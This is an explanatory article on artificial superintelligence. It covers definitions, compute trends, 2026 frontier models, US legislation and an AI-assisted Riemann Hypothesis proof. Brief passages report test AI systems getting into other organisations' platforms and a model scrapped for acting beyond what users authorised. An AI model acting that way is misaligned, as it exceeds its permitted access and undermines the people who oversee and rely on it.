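# Artificial superintelligence: what it means, what AI agents add to productivity, and how soon it could arrive

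## From today's AI models to the idea of superintelligence

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans at virtually all tasks. For most of the history of computing, it was a subject for philosophers, mathematicians and novelists. Since 2023, several of the largest technology companies have said they aim to build it, and governments have started to treat it as a practical matter.

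Two other terms describe systems that fall short of artificial superintelligence (ASI). Narrow AI does one kind of task, while artificial general intelligence (AGI) does most cognitive tasks about as well as a human. AlphaGo, a narrow AI program from the London company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. It was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else, so it was far from AGI or ASI. Definitions of ASI vary. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), describes it as a system more capable than large organisations of humans.

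### How language models work

Most of the current debate is about language models. A language model takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. To produce an answer, the computer picks one of the probable tokens, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. A page of prose takes several hundred repetitions. The same process can produce computer code or an instruction to open a file or search the web, because these can also be written as text.

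The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers, often hundreds of billions, in a long chain of multiplications and additions. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the developer runs the model over trillions of tokens from websites, books and code. At each position the model gives some probability *p* to the token that came next in the text. The error is −log *p*, which is zero if the model was certain and right, and large if it gave the true token almost no chance. An algorithm then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error. The model picks up grammar and geography this way, without anyone entering them by hand. For example, giving "Canberra" a high probability after "the capital of Australia is" makes the error smaller, so training pushes the parameters towards values that yield the right city.

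A model fresh from pre-training only continues the text it is given, so developers train it further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or an automatic check, such as running tests on a piece of code. Companies have used this method to train models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Automatic checks are easy to create in mathematics and programming but hard to create in fields such as fiction, which is probably one reason why progress has been so uneven across fields.

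A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, and customers pay for each token that goes in or comes out. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, which announces a model from November 2026, lists a price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The model has a context window of a million tokens, the most it can take in at once. Anything outside that window doesn't affect the answer unless a program fetches it. Such fetching helps turn a model into an AI agent, which is a model run in a loop with tools until it reaches a goal or someone stops it.

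### Compute and effective compute

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text needs roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Running the finished model takes about two operations per parameter per token. The model needs to be trained only once, and afterwards the owner of the chips can run many copies side by side. Human experts cannot be copied this way, and much of the later argument about superintelligence depends on that difference.

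Raw compute understates progress because methods improve too. Effective compute accounts for this by counting how much compute the old methods would have needed to do the same work. If a company has four times as many chips as last year and a new algorithm that reaches the same result with a third of the calculation, its effective compute is twelve times as large.

Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute by multiplying three yearly rates. Each year, better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, spending on hardware grows to about 2.5 times its previous level, and algorithms need about a third as much computation for the same performance. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. The estimate is uncertain, as they acknowledge. Some recent work puts the algorithmic gain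 at six times a year, which would raise the product to 22.5, while a halt in the growth of spending would lower it to 4.5.

Even in the low case, with better hardware and algorithms alone, Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. A job that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $250,000 in six years. They add that the fall could be slower in practice if more advanced models need much more compute, or if developers use the new capacity for research instead of serving customers. It is harder to estimate how much a tenfold increase in effective compute would improve AI's abilities. If each equal step in ability takes ten times the compute of the last, exponential growth in compute gives only linear progress.

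### How superintelligence became a stated goal

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used the term "superintelligence" early. In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that AI systems might exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years, and proposed an international body to inspect the most powerful projects. Two months later, the company created a team to work out how people could control such systems and promised it a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured so far. It dissolved the team in 2024. In January 2025, Altman wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI had begun to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence. That June, Mark Zuckerberg brought together the AI groups at Meta, the owner of Facebook, as Meta Superintelligence Labs.

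Opposition grew over the same years. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, but no company paused. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely.

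Governments first used milder terms than "superintelligence". The declaration that 28 countries and the European Union signed at Bletchley Park in November 2023 referred to "frontier AI". On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* describes the accord, which is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The companies had their own reasons to want such an agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that, after test versions of their systems got into other organisations' platforms online, OpenAI and Anthropic both said it would make sense to pace development.

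### Benchmarks and the strongest models of late 2026

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Once the best models score near 100% on a benchmark, it can no longer separate them, and researchers call it saturated. The research organisation Epoch AI addresses this problem by placing many benchmarks on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that relates a model's general capability to its expected score. In the simplest form, the score is 1/(1 + e^(−a(C−d))), where C is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the steepness of the curve. A model with C equal to d scores 50%. If the curve is steep, a small gain in capability takes models from very low to near-perfect scores, so the benchmark soon saturates.

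The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes another combined score, the Intelligence Index, but scores from different versions of it are not directly comparable. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026 with 64.9. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took it in late October with 59, according to Google's own account in PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*. The top score was lower because Artificial Analysis had moved to a new version of the index in between, not because models had become weaker.

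By late November 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google shared the top of the field, and a lead lasted weeks at most. Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon at the start of October and replaced it by mid-November with Gemini 4 Neon. The Free Press Journal counted Neon as Google's fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks (*Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. OpenAI had scrapped the previous version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because, according to Bloomberg, it was not satisfied with how well the model stayed within what users had authorised. Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second on its index, and Google says Neon is third, with a score of 61, so Fable 5.2 is most probably first.

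The ranking of models depends on the test and on who reports the results. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific work done through a computer's command line, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 74.6% for the new model and 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September model. Eight days later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claimed a score nine points above GPT-6 Astra's on the same benchmark. If both companies measured GPT-6 Astra the same way, that score would be about 77%, ahead of Fable 5.2. OpenAI also claims a 5.5-point lead over Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at 5% of the cost. These are vendors' figures about their own products, and none of the gaps is large enough to be strong evidence that one model is better.

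The differences in ability within a single model are more telling. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scores 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects. Its predecessor, released in September, scored 17.9%. The score more than doubled in about ten weeks, but the model still falls short on most of the projects. Results in mathematics are much stronger. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in his newsletter, thezvi, in late November that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, for over 160 years one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and that Anthropic had since cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so the main remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't match the real problem. The same issue of the newsletter calls AI systems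 "remarkably bad" at writing. Specialists use the term "jagged capability" for this mix of superhuman performance at some tasks and poor performance at others.

### The claim that links agents to superintelligence

Agents now work for much longer than it takes to answer a single question. Anthropic says that in its own testing, Fable 5.2 kept up loosely specified engineering work for days and coordinated hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand. Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched* relays two examples that Anthropic chose as showpieces: more than 1,000 agents helped build a working operating system from scratch in eight days, and a team of 1,000 put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into machine-checkable form in 30 hours.

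Agents do some AI research. Anthropic recommends Fable 5.2 for machine-learning experiments, including ablations, in which a researcher removes one component of a system to see what it contributed. OpenAI has a risk category for a model's ability to speed up AI development, and GPT-6.2 Astra is its first public model to reach the "high" level in that category, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

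Together, these facts suggest that AI agents could bring about ASI sooner than human effort alone would. As agents take on longer work, including AI research, they could speed up that research and help produce better models, which may speed it up again. Genewein and colleagues treat this feedback as a real possibility and say that nobody knows at what point friction would slow it down.

This chain is a hypothesis, and it could fail at several points. Long agent runs may need so much human checking that they save little time. Agents may speed up a laboratory's programming while its researchers still wait for chips and for experiments to finish. Or each improvement in AI may take so much more effort than the last that the extra help only keeps progress at its old pace. A laboratory could hand most of its coding to agents and still release its next model only slightly earlier.

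## How superintelligence is defined

Whether AI agents could soon bring about ASI depends partly on what counts as ASI. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in July 2025 that Meta defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way". This definition is hard to apply because it doesn't specify which tasks the AI has to be better at, which humans it has to beat and by how much, or how much time and what tools each side gets.

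### Tasks, humans, margin and time

Taken literally, "every way" includes plumbing, nursing and football, so an AI without a body couldn't qualify, however good it was at science. Most writers avoid this problem by counting only intellectual or cognitive tasks. If a definition requires an AI to outperform people at "all" tasks rather than "virtually all", a single exception, such as writing jokes, is enough to disqualify it.

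The choice of which humans to compare the AI with matters even more. An average adult can't read a chest X-ray, so an AI could beat the average adult at X-rays and still be useless to a hospital. The best human at each task is a much harder standard, because no one is the best at everything. The AI would have to beat one person at diagnosis, another at contract law and a third at composing. Organisations are even harder to beat at many tasks, such as designing an airliner, which no one could do alone.

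The Elo rating system measures how much better one chess player is than another. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), or 91% for a lead of 400 points. There is no such scale for writing history or running a company, so words like "far" and "greatly" in definitions of ASI don't specify a measurable margin.

What humans can do depends on their time and tools. A chemist with a year and a laboratory can solve problems that the same chemist couldn't solve in an afternoon with a pencil. Genewein and colleagues point out that better technology and education keep raising human performance, so the threshold in any definition relative to humans keeps rising too. At the extreme, people could build an ASI, use it as a tool and so match ASI at everything.

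### Six definitions compared

The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote the classic early definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good set the standard this high because he wanted to argue that such a machine could design better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities.

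The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "superintelligence". *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. An enhanced human brain could meet this definition, as could a computer.

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to make the comparison more exact by rating systems on generality and performance. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" system reaches the 99th. A Level 5, or "superhuman", system outperforms all humans, and a general system at that level is an ASI. Morris and colleagues add that an ASI might do things no human can, such as communicating with animals. Percentiles can't measure performance on those tasks because there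 are no human scores for comparison.

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement, which called for a ban on superintelligence, describes it as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This is close to Bostrom's wording, but it specifies "all humans" where his comparison is vaguer.

| Definition | Tasks | Compared with | Margin | Time and tools |
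|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | All intellectual activities | Any one person, however clever | "Far surpass" | Left open |
| Bostrom (2014) | Virtually all domains of interest | Humans in general | "Greatly exceeds" | Left open |
| Morris and colleagues (2023), Level 5 | A wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | Every human | Any | Left open |
| Zuckerberg (2025) | "In every way" | "Human intelligence" | Any | Left open |
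| Future of Life Institute (2025) | Essentially all cognitive tasks | All humans | "Significantly" | Left open |
| Genewein and colleagues (2026) | Virtually all tasks and domains of human activity | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Reliably better | Humans get ten years and the technology of 2010; the ASI takes about a tenth of the time or less |

The last column shows where the older definitions are weakest. A system that takes a minute to write a book as good as a novelist's best is faster than the novelist, but its writing is no better. Only the Google DeepMind definition addresses this difference between speed and quality.

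### DeepMind's bar in detail

Genewein and colleagues place AGI at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. For ASI, they compare the system with a large group of experts instead of an individual. One reason is that an ASI may itself consist of millions of instances working in parallel, and it is hard to say whether that is one individual or many. Comparing it with a whole organisation avoids the question.

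Genewein and colleagues then ask the reader to imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, with the technology and textbooks that existed in 2010. They compare this group to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. An ASI has to beat such groups reliably on virtually every task and finish in less time, "say by a factor of 10 or more". If the group had 30,000 experts, it would put in 300,000 person-years, and the ASI would have about one year to do better.

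The starting date is 2010 so that the humans can't build an ASI and give it the problem. Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years from then wouldn't be enough to build one. History supports them, since actual AI research had only reached GPT-3 by 2020, which was nowhere near ASI.

On many tasks, adding more people doesn't improve the result. Ten thousand poets won't write a better sonnet than the best of them would alone. The definition therefore compares an ASI with whichever human arrangement works best, either the strongest individual in the entire human population or a team of the ideal size. So an ASI has to beat the best poet at sonnets and something like the whole semiconductor industry at chip design.

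Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is an ASI if it does as well alone as with help from a large group of humans. They rejected it because it could set a much higher bar, as people who use AI may keep adding value even when the AI is far beyond human level. They also thought the name would mislead, since humans would still have to direct even a very powerful ASI towards results that people find worthwhile.

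This is the most specific of the six definitions, but it is still a thought experiment, because nobody will give 30,000 experts ten years and a set of 2010 computers to find the threshold. In practice, people would have to judge from cases where an AI solved problems that whole fields had failed to solve for decades. A few such cases in mathematics wouldn't show whether the AI also met the definition in medicine or law.

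### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

An AI could beat a large organisation by being faster, more numerous or cleverer, and Bostrom gives each of these a name.

A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a simulated human brain that runs 10,000 times faster than a biological one. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At that speed, a year of thought takes about 53 minutes. The gain is smaller when the mind has to wait for something outside itself, such as a cell culture to grow or a colleague to reply.

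A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. Companies and scientific communities already work on this principle. They do well on problems that can be divided into parts, such as building a spacecraft, but badly on problems that one mind has to hold all at once. Adding members or improving communication between them raises the collective's performance.

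A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. It is the hardest of the three to picture. Bostrom compares its advantage over humans to the advantage humans have over other animals. Chimpanzees still could not do algebra if there were more of them or if they thought faster. He also doubts that an office building full of hack writers could produce the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, which Marcel Proust wrote largely alone.

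Bostrom argues that the distinction matters less in the long run, because any one of the three forms could develop the technology to create the other two. It matters a great deal in the short run, because a developer with one human-level system could easily copy it to start building a collective superintelligence, but would need a better model for a quality superintelligence.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

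Some researchers have tried to define intelligence without mentioning humans. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter did so in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Both are also among the 14 authors of *From AGI to ASI*. Their informal definition is that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version is a single sum:

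Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent, any rule that picks the next action from what has happened so far. Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's intelligence score. An environment μ is a world with a task in it, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within a limit. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1.

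K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. A realistic hospital needs a much longer program than noughts and crosses. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity, so simpler environments count for more. Without such weighting, the sum over infinitely many environments could be infinite.

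Suppose there are only two environments, one with a complexity of 2 bits and a weight of 1/4, the other with a complexity of 5 bits and a weight of 1/32. Agent A scores 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.2 in the complex one, while agent B scores 0.8 and 1.0. A's weighted total is 0.225 + 0.00625 = 0.23125, and B's is 0.2 + 0.03125, also 0.23125. B scores five times as high as A in the complex environment, but scoring 0.1 lower in the simple one cancels out that advantage.

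The score makes intelligence a continuum. An agent that earns slightly more reward in a single environment has a slightly higher Υ, and the formula has no special point at the level of a median human, a leading expert or a corporation. People can therefore set the threshold for superintelligence wherever they find it useful, just as they can choose the height at which to call someone tall. Genewein and colleagues accept this and use the measure only as a guide. They require a large gap between AGI and ASI but otherwise leave both thresholds loose. The top of the scale, however, is defined as the score of AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter that maximises Υ but that no computer could run exactly.

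The measure has serious drawbacks as a practical test. No program can work out K(μ) for every environment, so nobody can calculate the exact score of a person or a model. In 2011, Legg and Joel Veness tried an approximation on simple learning programs, using a sample of environments. The score also depends on the programming language used to measure program length. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a suitable choice of language can bring any computable agent arbitrarily close to the maximum score. And because Υ is an average, a system could score very high and still be worse than a child at a particular task, a possibility that the "virtually all tasks" definitions try to rule out. Genewein and colleagues suggest that people who find "all computable tasks" too broad could limit the set to tasks of current and future human interest.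 That would make the measure more relevant, but someone would have to choose the tasks.

### One imagined system under each definition

Suppose a company builds an AI that matches a leading professional in every intellectual field but never outperforms the best living person at anything. It thinks at human speed, and the company runs a million copies of it.

Under Good's definition, the copies together are probably not an ultraintelligent machine. They would do far more work than any one person, but Good requires the machine to surpass people at all intellectual activities, and extra copies hardly help with some of these. In 1999, for example, Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won an internet game against more than 50,000 people who voted on each move.

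Morris and colleagues would rate the system as "expert" (Level 3) or "virtuoso" (Level 4). Their levels measure how well a system does a task, so a million copies of a lawyer at the 99th percentile would still be at the 99th percentile. The system also falls short of Zuckerberg's definition and the Future of Life Institute's, since it equals the best humans without surpassing them. It would still fall short if "all humans" meant humanity's combined output, because the copies would be outnumbered even in research. UNESCO counted almost nine million full-time-equivalent researchers worldwide in 2018.

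The system is most likely to qualify as superintelligent under the definition in Bostrom's book. A million tireless experts with the same training and instant communication could amount to a collective superintelligence, if they worked together well enough. Bostrom's earlier article, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, partly because nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. That objection doesn't apply here, because any one copy could hold the conversation. The main doubt is whether identical copies would also make identical mistakes, since a million experts are no better than one at finding a flaw they all overlook.

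Genewein and colleagues, discussing nearly the same case, say that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but not above it, would arguably be a form of superintelligence, between their AGI and their ASI. The million copies bring the system closer to ASI. If a project of 300,000 person-years could be divided perfectly among them, they would finish it in under four months. But if even a tenth of a ten-year project has to be done in sequence, that part takes a year at human speed, which is all the time the definition allows. The system would probably meet the definition for checking the world's software but not for developing a deep new theory.

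So people could agree on every fact about this system and still disagree about whether it counts as superintelligence. Someone who counts the million experts as ASI should also expect ASI sooner than someone waiting for a machine that outthinks the best human in every field.

### Superintelligence in American bills

Lawmakers in the United States have set the bar lower than most of the researchers. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025. Under this bill, "artificial superintelligence" is AI that has three characteristics or that someone could easily modify to have them:

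- It can operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It can potentially modify or enhance its own functions in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control, which poses "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

The million experts would probably qualify as an artificial superintelligence under this bill. They match humans in every field, and since that includes AI research, they could plausibly alter themselves. An AI far cleverer than any human wouldn't qualify if it couldn't change itself. Unlike the six definitions above, the bill also requires the AI to be dangerous.

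The exact wording matters little in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which uses the definition only to guide research. The Department of Energy would test advanced systems, help Congress judge whether they could reach superintelligence and draw up options for dealing with it, including nationalisation. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Its definition matters much more because the bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations.

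In their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar count a system as superintelligent if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. The second is that it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government. The million experts meet the first condition, and so does a single copy. They don't specify in the summary which humans the system has to match. If matching average humans is enough, the ban would also cover AGI as Genewein and colleagues define it.

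Under the sponsors' own summary, the bill would ban a system that equals human experts but never beats them. Press reports have blurred this by describing only systems that outperform humans. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability, ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* uses "superior to humans in most domains", and The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* uses "surpasses".

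Both bills also set a threshold for the number of operations used in training, a test that regulators could apply more easily. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, who would face fines of at least $1 million a day if they deployed such a system without taking part in the testing programme. The House version of the Sanders–Casar bill generally applies its pause on advanced AI to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would fall below both thresholds. Training operations are an imperfect measure of ability because algorithms keep improving, and the House bill would have the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence adjust its threshold annually. Both versions of the Sanders–Casar bill went to committee, and the Republican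 majority in Congress is unlikely to pass them.

### "Super Intelligence" as an official name for AI

The Trump administration instead uses the term as a new name for artificial intelligence. On 29 September 2026 the president signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, an executive order that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The full text is in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. The change applies to letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but agencies don't have to alter older regulations or contracts.

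The order gives "Super Intelligence" the definition that federal law already gives artificial intelligence, in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. It sets no minimum level of ability, so it can cover a spam filter or a program that suggests films. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill uses a nearly identical definition of AI but treats superintelligence as a small and dangerous subset of it.

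Trump had proposed the new name a week earlier at the United Nations, arguing that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. The Hindustan Times links the change to public hostility towards AI and cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails. The order gives a different reason, that today's systems do much more than imitate human intelligence.

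Other official names follow the same usage. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that the force includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence dates from the same day as the order, so the term in its title probably also means AI in general. These names are not evidence that the government believes ASI exists.

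The official definition may still change. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a legal definition that reflects the abilities of the newest systems. In late November Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026), a binding requirement for listed companies would probably need a formal rule with a cost-benefit analysis, and companies could challenge it in court as compelled speech.

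## Hard cases for the definition

An AI system is an ASI under the researchers' definitions only if it beats humans at virtually everything, regardless of what a government calls it. Some results from 2026 are hard to judge by that standard, either because a human and a model did the work together or because a model's score depended heavily on the software around it.

### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

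The Riemann Hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a standard formula gives about 78,628, which is 130 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the error for primes up to X never grows much faster than the square root of X, which is 1,000 in this case. Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function: apart from the negative even integers, every number at which the function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2.

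On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page letter and a very large body of code. He said that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis and a generalised version that covers a wider family of functions.

The proof builds on one that Sergei Stepanov found in 1969 for a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov's method counts the solutions of an equation by building a polynomial that has a zero repeated *m* times at every solution. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so the equation has at most D/*m* solutions. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by taking derivatives, but whole numbers have no derivatives, so Alpöge needed a substitute.

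According to his letter, which thezvi quotes, Alpöge was already combining two ideas in a simplified version of the problem, and he guided Claude to the matching situation in the real one. The substitute is a long chain of transformations called theta lifts, each of which mimics a repeated zero. Claude suggested using √X lifts for a sum over numbers up to X, which means 1,000 lifts for numbers up to a million.

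Alpöge chose the direction, and Claude worked out much of the rest. He wrote that near the end it "far outpaced me". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. He took his account of them from a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense". When he announced the proof, it was unclear how much computing power they had used, according to Antena 3's *Un matematician spune că a rezolvat cu AI unul dintre marile mistere*, which relays a Washington Post report.

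An earlier attempt gives some idea of how much the human mattered. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis but had produced a new partial result. Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 agents vet its approaches, while the staff did little more than tell it to "believe in itself" and keep going, according to Scientific American. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medal winner, saw "no pathway" from those approaches to the full hypothesis. Three months later, Claude resolved the hypothesis with Alpöge choosing the approach. However, he used an internal version of Claude that may have been stronger than the one in August, so the comparison doesn't isolate his contribution.

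### The checks and what is still missing

The original proof is about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. No one could read all of it, but a small program, Lean's kernel, can check every step. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another, according to the Hindustan Times.

The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain Lean and its main mathematical library, declared "full confidence" in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after the release. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code exactly matched the library's statement of the hypothesis, which experts in number theory had already vetted. This largely removes the risk that the code proves something other than the hypothesis. Several kernels also accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification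 files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported separate checks at MIT and the University of Waterloo, with no errors. A graduate student's claim to have found a fatal flaw spread widely online, but the experts' checks have held up, according to Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale* (2026).

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a compact version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. The compact version proves the same theorems in less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein finished checking it the next day, and six kernels accepted it. Most of the original code was evidently unnecessary, as Alpöge had guessed. He had claimed that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, but admitted on 23 November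 that this was a joke. Landymore (2026) puts the real figure at 60,000 pages in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

By early December there was still no complete account that a mathematician could follow. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with help from three AI systems, but it rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright and takes some inputs from the Lean code. The New York University mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł objected that mathematics is about the question "why?", which the proof "doesn't answer" at all, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand.

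The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to give Alpöge the $1 million prize it offers for a solution. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The proof comes close to meeting Google DeepMind's test for ASI, in which an AI has to beat a whole field of experts. Mathematicians had failed to solve this problem for 167 years, but they never put tens of thousands of coordinated people on it, and Claude didn't work alone. One person might also have been able to solve the problem. On the same day as Alpöge, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof after almost 12 years of work without AI. Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, called it credible and without major gaps, according to Off the Kuff's *Has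 the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Masullo says it isn't fit for submission. If his proof holds up, Claude's advantage on this problem may have been mostly speed.

### Does the skill carry over to other work?

Two days after the announcement, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". TheWrap quotes his argument that the remaining gaps before models greatly surpass humanity in every field "are no longer intelligence" but domain know-how, "plumbing" (presumably the work of connecting models to tools and data) and experimentation. Wang also wrote that models would clearly become intelligent enough to automate all AI research (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*). After a backlash, he added that the path he described was "not inevitable".

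The gaps Wang lists are large, because know-how and experiments make up much of the work in medicine and engineering, and a cleverer model doesn't remove the wait for the results of a five-year drug trial. His main examples of progress were cyber capabilities, agents that had become useful general assistants, and coding, which he called nearly solved. In coding and cyber work, software can often check within seconds whether an attempt has worked.

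Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, made the narrower prediction that the methods behind the proof will "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", and he counts making better AI among those things. One plausible mechanism is reinforcement learning, which needs a grader. Lean is close to a perfect one because it accepts a correct proof and rejects an almost correct one.

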